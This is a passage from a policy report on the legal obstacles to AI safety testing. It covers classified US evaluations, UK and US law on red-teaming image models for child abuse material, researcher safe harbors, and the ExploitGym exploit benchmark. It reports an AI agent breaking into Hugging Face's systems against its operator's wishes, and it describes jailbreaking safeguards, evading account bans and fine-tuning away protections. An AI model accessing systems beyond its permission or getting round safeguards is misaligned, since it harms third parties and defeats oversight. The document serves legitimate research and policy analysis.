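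Secrecy about the framework's rules is much harder to defend than secrecy about the test questions. A list of who may become a trusted partner, or a procedure for disputing a designation, contains no exploit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or even which companies the government had invited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a commercial head start.

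The nonprofit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records in September through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

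### An independent check with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, accepts that the benchmark should stay classified. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch an error.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud computing services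 after an outside assessment. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts.

This would be better than having no check, particularly against technical mistakes, but it would do less against political pressure. The contracts that make the centers convenient also make them dependent on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that disagreed with the NSA would probably have to do so in a classified report. Congress could strengthen the check by requiring the centers to send their disagreements to its intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports.

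The federation's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital network or a water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so the government could do this first.

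Neither proposal would help a developer's engineers, most of whom have no clearance, fix a weakness found in a classified test. The order already allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the NNSA's risk indicators are a possible model for doing so. The NSA could keep the tasks and the intelligence behind them to itself, and give the developer a description of the dangerous behavior precise enough to build a filter from. The NSA could then test the filter on its own classified examples and return only the score.

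## Testing image models for child sexual abuse material

The law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case of a law that makes a safety test itself an offense. An evaluator who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have committed a serious crime. Almost anyone could recognize such an image, whereas an evaluator without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is right.

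### How a successful test breaks the law

Suppose the imaginary developer's new model can also make pictures, and a red-teamer tests whether its safeguards stop people from creating sexual images of children. The log will contain only refusals if the safeguards hold, but if they fail, the company will have an illegal image on its servers and a record of which employee made it. Sending the image to the engineer who could fix the fault might count as distributing it.

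British law covers AI images through the term "pseudo-photograph", which means an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The law applies whether or not the child exists. *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes creating or possessing such material as an offense "regardless of intent". There is good reason for this strictness, because if a good purpose were enough, anyone caught with these images could say they had been testing a model.

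UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* slightly overstates the law when it calls creation and possession illegal "in all contexts". The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defenses. Older statutes also provide defenses for possessing an image for a legitimate reason and for making one when necessary to prevent or investigate crime. But a tester would have to prove such a defense in court, after an arrest, and few companies would ask an employee to take that risk. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote more carefully in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

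Even a test that produces no illegal image might expose a developer to prosecution, because English law also punishes attempts. The legally safest course is therefore to test very little, which leaves the developer unable to confirm that its safeguards work.

### What developers do instead

According to UK AISI, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". A developer can search its training data for known abuse images, check whether its filters detect a forbidden request before the model produces anything, and test the model on related lawful content.

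These are proxy tests, and they have the same weaknesses as the proxies used in biology. A filter that blocks every request on a test list may miss one that nobody thought to include. A model's skill with lawful content suggests what it could do without safeguards, but not how well the safeguards would resist a determined person. Even searching the training data is unreliable. In their joint safety protocol, UK AISI and Thorn, a child safety organization, list detecting CSAM in training data and model outputs among the unsolved technical problems.

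A worrying result from an indirect test is still reason enough to strengthen a model's safeguards. A direct test is most justified afterward, when the developer needs to know whether the new safeguards work.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child abuse images online and has them taken down. According to its *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the IWF recorded 199 reports of AI-generated material between January 1 and October 31, 2024, and 426 in the same period of 2025.

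A "report" here means a webpage, which may hold one image or many. The number of individual AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). But the number in the most serious legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, or from 41% to 56% of the total. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a later Home Office factsheet, gives 3,443 AI videos for the whole of 2025 and a percentage increase that implies 13 the year before.

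The government's headline phrase, "more than doubled", is true of webpages but not of images. The figures also depend on where analysts looked. They are good evidence of a serious problem, but they do not show how much of the material came from models whose developers would have caught the fault with a better test.

### The UK testing defense

The Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorize tests of "image-generators", models made or adapted to produce child abuse images. On November 12, 2025, the government tabled amendments to replace it with a broader power. According to Hanson's letter, the new power also covers other child abuse content, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

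Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense when they investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether people could use it that way. Section 112 lists the offenses the defense can cover, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The table gives the main ones for England and Wales.

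| What a test might involve | Offenses the defense can cover |
|---|---|
| Photographic or photorealistic sexual images of children | Making, distributing or possessing them |
| Other sexual images of children, such as drawings | Possessing them |
| A model made or adapted to produce child abuse images | The new image-generator offense |
| Text that advises on abusing children | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
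| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |
| Sexual images of adults without their consent | Creating, requesting or sharing them |

The image-generator offense carries up to five years in prison for adapting, possessing or supplying such a model. Without a testing defense, an investigator could be prosecuted for possessing a suspect model, even before generating any images with it.

The government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that the Secretary of State could authorize staff in the Home Office or another department. UK AISI expects only "a small number of organisations" to qualify. The Act does not exclude academics, but neither the government nor UK AISI mentions them as likely testers, so the defense may not apply to a university researcher.

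The Act leaves the conditions to the Secretary of State, who can set them in the regulations or attach them to each authorization, and can change, suspend or withdraw an authorization. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the cost of approving and monitoring them. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect the wellbeing of the researchers, who may have to look at what a model produces.

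Regulations may also make it an offense for authorized testers to breach their conditions, punishable by at most a fine. That seems light compared with five years in prison, but it need not be the only penalty, because the defense covers only activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. On a natural reading, an employee who kept images for personal use would fall outside the defense and could be prosecuted for the original offense. The fine seems better suited to a company that tests in good faith but stores its results carelessly. Since the Act does not specify which breaches would make a tester lose the defense altogether, the regulations should specify them.

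### Why ministers left the details for later

According to the memorandum, so much is left to regulations because the conditions will be technical, AI changes quickly, and ministers may need to approve a new tester promptly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but they do not vote on individual authorizations, which the government regards as an administrative matter.

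This is a reasonable way to write rules for a fast-moving technology, but it gives ministers wide discretion. They can also change the list of offenses by regulation, which would widen or narrow the defense without a new Act. A committee of the Scottish Parliament (2026) decided in January to ask the Scottish and UK governments about the power.

The same Act takes a different approach to tools for making fake intimate images of people. Making or supplying such a tool is an offense, but anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime has a defense. Testers don't have to apply for it in advance, so they can start at once, but they risk failing to prove it in court later. With authorization, testers have to wait, but they know before they start that their work is legal. For child abuse images, authorization is probably better as long as the wait isn't indefinite,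 because a tester who misjudged the law could face prison and offenders could easily claim to be testing.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and its testing provisions came into force on June 29. But those provisions only give ministers the power to create a defense for authorized testing. By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have made the necessary regulations or authorized anyone. Until it does both, a company that runs a direct test is in much the same legal position as it was before the November 2025 announcement.

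### The position in the United States

US federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images. Since 2003 the definition has included computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, as well as images altered to show an identifiable child. The Supreme Court has given some constitutional protection to images that involve no real child, so the limits of the law are unsettled. A tester might be able to argue this in court, but a company could not safely rely on it.

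One federal defense protects a person who possessed fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, destroyed them or reported them to the police. It could help an employee who came across an image by accident, but it is poorly suited to a team that deliberately tests whether a model will produce such images, and it does not cover production. Online services that discover apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. The law protects them when they make those reports, but that protection does not permit them to create new images for a test.

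In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI proposed that the Justice Department give "responsible AI companies" immunity for legitimate child safety red-teaming. The tests would take place under strict containment and follow protocols cleared by the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section or by a "similarly reputable" body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

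Like the British scheme, OpenAI's proposal would require approval beforehand. In Britain a minister authorizes a particular tester, whereas under the proposal an outside body might approve a protocol that any "responsible" company could follow. That would be quicker and would suit a developer that tests every new model, but a private nonprofit could then decide whether conduct that is otherwise a federal crime goes unpunished. The letter mentions no penalty for breaking the protocol and no protection for independent evaluators, who are more likely than a developer to publish an embarrassing result.

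It is unclear whether the Justice Department has acted on the request. Even if it agreed, its promise would not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their states' laws against such images, and a later administration could withdraw the promise. Congress could offer firmer protection by adding a narrow exception to the statute, ideally one that also limited liability under state law.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

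Child safety campaigners mostly welcomed the British defense, but some thought developers should have to do more. Applying for authorization is voluntary, so a company that would rather not know what its model can do need not apply. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to use the new provision.

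Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed amending the bill to make online services, including generative AI services, assess the risk that people could use them to create CSAM (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A later version would have required providers regulated under the Online Safety Act to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill* papers). Solicitor News reported that peers voted against the proposal.

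The government answered that other laws already put pressure on companies. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the Online Safety Act requires services to find and remove illegal content, and that the bill would ban image generators and let developers test their models directly. But a duty to remove images applies after somebody has made them. A peer who supported Kidron's amendment also argued that the Act's categories of "search" and "user-to-user" services do not neatly cover generative AI. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the same peer said that voluntary commitments and later civil enforcement were "simply not enough".

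The peers had the stronger argument, at least on assessing risk. Companies can assess risk without generating illegal images, so they could begin with indirect methods while they wait for the regulations. Requiring every developer to test directly is harder to defend, because it would greatly increase the number of places that produce and hold this material, which is what a small group of authorized testers is meant to avoid. It would be better to require every developer of a capable image model to assess the risk, and to have an authorized specialist carry out any direct tests that are needed.

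### Abuse of the exemption and harm to victims

Any legal exemption might attract people with a sexual interest in children, and material could leak even from an honest organization. Neither risk is new, because police officers and IWF analysts already handle such images. The BBC describes the IWF as one of only a few charities in the world licensed to search for them. The experience of the police and the IWF shows that organizations can do this work under supervision, though an AI company would start without the IWF's three decades of practice.

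The harm to victims is a more difficult objection because it applies even if everyone follows the rules. According to the government's factsheet, AI images often show real children, including known victims of abuse, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. Large numbers of these images can also make it harder for the police to identify children who need help. Kerry Smith, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, said that AI tools let offenders victimize survivors "all over again".

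Most of these harms come from people circulating or using the images, and a contained test that destroys its output would avoid them. The test would still wrong a real child whose likeness appeared in an image, even if only one tester saw it. The IWF nevertheless supports testing, which suggests that people who work closely with this material think testing can prevent more harm than it causes. The conditions could reduce the remaining harm by forbidding the use of any real child's likeness, requiring software to screen the output before a person sees it, and ending the test once it has established that a safeguard fails. Further images would add little to what the developer needs to know.

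Testing before release will also miss some of the worst misuse. UK AISI warns that checks on a base model cannot fully prevent such misuse, particularly when people can download the model and run it themselves. Offenders adapt ordinary models by training them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found one anonymous webpage linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights therefore needs to know how easily others could undo its safeguards. The British power allows that kind of test because it covers the offense of adapting a model as well as that of making an image.

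## Legal protection for researchers who test security and safeguards

In Britain, a developer must wait for a minister's authorization before testing an image model directly for illegal images. A researcher needs only an account to test a public chatbot, though the testing may break the company's rules. Suppose a university scientist buys an ordinary subscription to the imaginary developer's chatbot and, without telling the company, tries to get past its biology safeguards with prompts. The company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. It might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law in the US, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

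### The account and the contract

A chatbot's terms of service are a contract and usually include a usage policy that lists what customers may not ask for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The terms also let companies close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

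Losing an account can disrupt several of a researcher's projects if they depend on the same model. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had helped show that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

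US contract law offers little protection to researchers who break a company's terms in the public interest. They have to rely on the company's promises, usually in a safe harbor, which is a statement that the company will not sue or punish people who meet its conditions.

### The federal anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and the injured company can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, holding that people who are entitled to access information do not break the law by accessing it for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a customer who uses her own account to ask questions the provider forbids has probably not accessed anything that was off-limits to her.

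Companies may still call unwelcome testing "hacking". Longpre and colleagues mention that OpenAI used the word against the *New York Times*, which had tested ChatGPT before suing over copyright. OpenAI made the accusation while trying to get the case dismissed, not in a claim under the CFAA.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links such limits on prosecution to the *Van Buren* decision.

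Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need the deputy's approval. Calling something research does not excuse bad faith. The department's example is a person who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner.

As JD Supra points out, the policy does not stop a company from filing a civil lawsuit. It also does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. Its wording is a poor fit for AI safety. A chatbot that leaks other customers' messages clearly has a security flaw, but one that gives good advice about a pathogen may not. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects organizations with outside security testers, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry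 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

### The law against breaking digital locks

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for another to cover tests for discrimination, false information and other problems that may not count as security flaws. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favor of specific protection for this research.

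The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, refused the exemption but acknowledged that this kind of testing is valuable. The reasons for the refusal helped researchers because, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office concluded that section 1201 does not cover three common methods: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The center has an interest in this reading, because the Hacking Policy Council, which it hosts, had asked for it.

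An exemption would have given researchers a firmer defense. The Copyright Office's interpretation gives them a strong argument against a threatened lawsuit, but a court could disagree with it, and it covers only the methods the office considered. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias would probably still violate section 1201. The next round of exemption rulemaking is due in 2027.

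The table applies these rules to four things that an uninvited researcher might do.

| What she does | Terms of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks a chatbot past its safeguards on her own account | Usually a breach | A federal charge is unlikely; a civil claim would be uncertain | Does not apply, on the Copyright Office's reading |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Riskier, since the company has withdrawn its permission | Does not apply, on the same reading |
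| Reads other customers' conversations | A breach | A serious risk; the good-faith policy helps only if she avoids harm | Depends on how she got in |
| Breaks encryption to test a model for bias | Probably a breach | Depends on whose computer she uses | Probably a violation |

### Britain's unfinished reform

British researchers have weaker formal protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans unauthorized access to computers and contains no specific defense for good-faith research. The Record reported in May 2026 that a researcher at a company that works with the police had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and then told a senior officer. The officer advised the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Federal prosecutors in the United States have given researchers a similar assurance in writing.

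On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that lobbies for reform. In February 2026, a parliamentary committee debated adding a defense to a bill on network security. One argument in that debate was that the United States and Israel have become more resilient because their rules are more favorable (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*). The same month, when asked about people who track criminal groups, Jarvis said a review was still under way (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)).

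The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, placed the reform in the National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this "a genuine turning point" but said the test would be whether the bill contained a clear, workable defense. The Record described the planned protections as limited. Even broader protections might not help the researcher with the biology questions. Jarvis spoke of people who spot vulnerabilities, so British law could leave the same doubt as the US charging policy about whether a dangerous answer is a security flaw.

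Belgium has had such a defense in law since February 2023. People may look for vulnerabilities in Belgian systems without the owner's permission if they have no harmful intent, do no more than they need to, report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and get the center's consent before publishing. This gives researchers more certainty than a charging policy does, but less control over when the public hears about a flaw.

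### ExploitGym and the use of real software flaws

Anti-hacking laws mainly concern other people's computers, so evaluators can avoid much of the legal risk by attacking copies of software on their own machines. ExploitGym, released in May 2026, uses this approach to test whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out many steps by itself) can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

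Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project with colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University. Zhun Wang of Berkeley had already worked on CyberGym, a 2025 test of how well agents find and analyze flaws. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller was building a prototype test of exploitation at the Max Planck Institute when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk there. Schiller learned afterward that the CyberGym team was planning something similar, and the two groups joined forces. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also co-authors. The companies commented on the design, provided access to models and helped run some experiments, while the academics developed the benchmark and the method.

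*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs in 161 software projects, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, an AI agent gets the flawed software, an input that triggers the flaw and a short description. The agent has to make the software run unauthorized code and prove this by retrieving a secret value. A second AI agent checks whether the first one used the intended flaw.

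In the main experiment, the team switched off the standard defenses that make flaws harder to exploit and gave each agent two hours per task. It then repeated the successful tasks with the defenses on.

| Model | Successes with defenses off | Successes with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
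| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The best model therefore solved about 17% of the tasks in the easier condition and 5% in the harder one. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the team extended the limit to six hours, so its score partly reflects the time allowed. Its marking was also slightly less reliable, because only a Claude-based AI judge marked Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while two different AI judges marked most models. In a check against human experts, the Claude-based judge was wrong on two of 58 runs, both times in the agent's favor. That error rate would not change the ranking. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

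Because the team tested on copies, it didn't need permission from software owners, but it still needed permission from the companies whose models it tested. It used OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access programs, which turn off some safeguards for approved security researchers. When the team switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress toward an exploit in the rest. A researcher with an ordinary account would have learned how well the filters worked, but almost nothing about the model's ability to write exploits.

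All the flaws in the test set come from public sources, and developers had fixed every one before the team included it. But fixes protect only people who install them, so a successful run still produces a working attack on anyone who has not. The team does not have a solution to every task, so the models' successful attacks are the nearest thing to an answer key. The automatic marking that makes the test convenient could also help someone train a model to write better exploits.

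The agents also found flaws that the team had not given them. Mythos Preview used a different flaw from the intended one in 69 of the 226 tasks where it retrieved the secret value, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 210. Some of these may be well-known flaws in old software, but a run could uncover one that nobody has fixed. Wang and colleagues promise to report any such flaw privately and withhold the details until a fix is available or 90 days have passed.

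Tests run on copies can still reach other people's computers. Decipher reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on ExploitGym in an internal test. A good-faith policy written for a person who deliberately accesses a computer gives little guidance on an AI agent that does so against its operator's wishes.

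### Seven developers in 2024

Trusted-access programs help researchers whom a company has chosen to admit. Longpre and colleagues examined the protection that seven developers offered other researchers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection. Several had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the team found an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

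The paper proposed two voluntary promises. In one, a "legal safe harbor", a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or make claims against them under section 1201, to treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, and to waive any terms of service that forbade it. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith.

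A "technical safe harbor" would protect the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they granted. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, because a company cannot waive criminal law. The British testing defense for illegal images exists for that reason. A company cannot waive export controls either, so the researcher with the biology questions would still need to be careful about who saw the answers.

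### What companies offer now

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to policymakers, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. Almost a year after the original paper, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection.

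The terms CyberScoop described in early 2026 remained narrow. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered people who test its information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do only what is needed to prove it exists. Anthropic supported their right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI ran a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selected through applications and commissioned for particular tasks. IBM (2025) adopted a safe harbor that also refers to security flaws and does not mention other kinds of AI failure.

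On January 20, 2026, HackerOne tried to fill the gap by launching the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers could adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), an organization that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls. A hospital that used the imaginary developer's model in its chatbot could therefore authorize tests of the chatbot but could not make the promise on the developer's behalf.

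HackerOne's documentation explicitly protects attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which many company policies leave out. It states that the organization should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the organization cannot remove the protection afterward. If the organization and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice in security research. That could be difficult for hazardous tests, since security researchers have no established custom for how many questions about a pathogen are enough.

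The framework also doesn't change each organization's list of permitted targets, so a company could adopt the promise and leave its main model off the list. HackerOne's documentation describes the AI version as protecting more than security research, but it still defines good-faith research in terms of a "security flaw or vulnerability", much as the Justice Department does.

It is hard to tell how many organizations have signed up. New customers get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default, but they have to choose the AI version. Neither HackerOne's documentation nor SiliconANGLE's report of the launch names an adopter. The best available clue is adoption of the older safe harbor, which pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found in 171 of the 590 programs (29%) visible to one researcher's account. pwnkit did not publish its underlying data, and those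 programs may not be typical. Still, if fewer than a third had adopted a safe harbor first issued in 2022, the AI version is probably not yet widely adopted.

### Does legal risk deter research?

Supporters of safe harbors say that legal risk deters useful tests. Much of their evidence is testimony. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who described delaying studies, sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts, and choosing milder attacks over dangerous ones. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less established researchers worry about hurting their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

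The 2024 paper acknowledges that this sample left out people who had decided against doing such research, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the people who gave the testimony were also campaigning for a remedy, which could bias the sample in the other direction.

The suspensions are firmer evidence of the risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The lawsuits and legal threats they cited came mainly from traditional security research and social media, so the usual penalty for AI testers seems to have been losing an account.

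Fear of suspension may also have influenced which models researchers tested. Much of the testing before 2024 was on Meta's Llama models, which people could run on their own machines without an account that could be suspended. But Llama also let them study a model's internals, so this fear cannot be the whole explanation.

Surveys of British security researchers are more systematic. An industry submission to the UK Parliament reported that 71% of threat intelligence researchers, who track hackers and their methods, worried about accidentally breaking the Computer Misuse Act. Two-thirds of respondents to a Home Office call for evidence thought the act gave legitimate work too little protection. These figures measure opinions, and people with complaints are more likely to answer a call for evidence. The Record reports a claim by industry bodies that some British firms already move sensitive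 research to countries with clearer laws, which is closer to evidence of behavior. None of this evidence is about AI, but AI safety researchers have a similar legal worry.

Legal risk did not stop researchers from testing commercial chatbots. Longpre and colleagues list many published attacks on them, all from a period when companies' terms forbade such work. But legal risk may have influenced what people studied. That would be a particular problem for hazardous material, because tests involving weapons or malicious code look most like the misuse that companies are trying to catch.

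OpenAI widened its promise of legal protection in 2024 while other developers kept narrower ones, so a better study could compare how much outside testing each company's models attracted before and after the change. It would have to account for differences in popularity and access. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the deterrent effect of legal risk is plausible but unmeasured.

### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbor?

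Attackers might claim to be researchers to gain legal protection. To address this, Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people did, which a court or other reviewer could check afterward. Anyone who broke the law, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection. HackerOne's documentation and the Justice Department's policy both exclude extortion on the same principle.

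This is a good answer for lawsuits. Someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be deterred by a breach-of-contract claim, so a promise not to sue gives that person very little. It could help a university a great deal if its lawyers have to approve a project.

Judging good faith after the fact works less well for decisions about account access. If a company leaves an account open while its owner repeatedly asks for help with a pathogen, it cannot take back the answers if the owner turns out to have acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor, but they consider it solvable.

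Developers could offer the legal promise to everyone who follows the rules, whatever the subject, and vary the protection for accounts by subject. For tests of bias or offensive language, a fair appeal after a suspension would probably protect accounts well enough. For weapons and exploits, advance vetting by a university or nonprofit is worth the delay. The researcher with the biology questions would then file a short plan stating which safeguards she meant to test and when she would stop. The company could monitor her account as usual and suspend it if her questions went well beyond the plan.

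## Getting access to the model and its weights

A promise of fair treatment may keep a university researcher's account open, but she can still only type questions and read the answers. Evaluators invited by a developer can get much deeper access, up to reading and changing the numerical values inside the model. Deeper access generally makes a test more reliable, but it also makes a leak more damaging. In most cases, the developer alone decides how much access to grant.

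### Questions and answers only

At the shallowest level, which researchers call "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers and sees its outputs. This access can still be extensive. Charnock and colleagues include a helpful-only version of the model, the model with its classifiers switched off, its written reasoning, and "checkpoints", which are copies saved at different points in training. Black-box access is enough for uplift studies, and it was enough for the questions and long conversations in the imaginary biology evaluation.

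Black-box testing shows evaluators only a sample of what a model might say. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks it 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. Those figures are for a single wording of the question, and nobody can try every wording. The method has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

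This level of access reveals little that would help someone copy the model. It can still allow serious misuse, because anyone who steals a login to a helpful-only model can ask it dangerous questions without having the weights.

### Probabilities and fine-tuning

"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply the ones for each token in a given answer to find how likely the model is to write it. This calculation might replace thousands of attempts to get the model to produce the answer.

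The calculation works best for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For a written answer, it gives only a minimum, because the model could word the same advice in many other ways. The evaluator also needs the dangerous answer in advance, which makes the answer key hazardous.

At this level, evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that prompting misses. It also shows how easily someone could train the safeguards away, which matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

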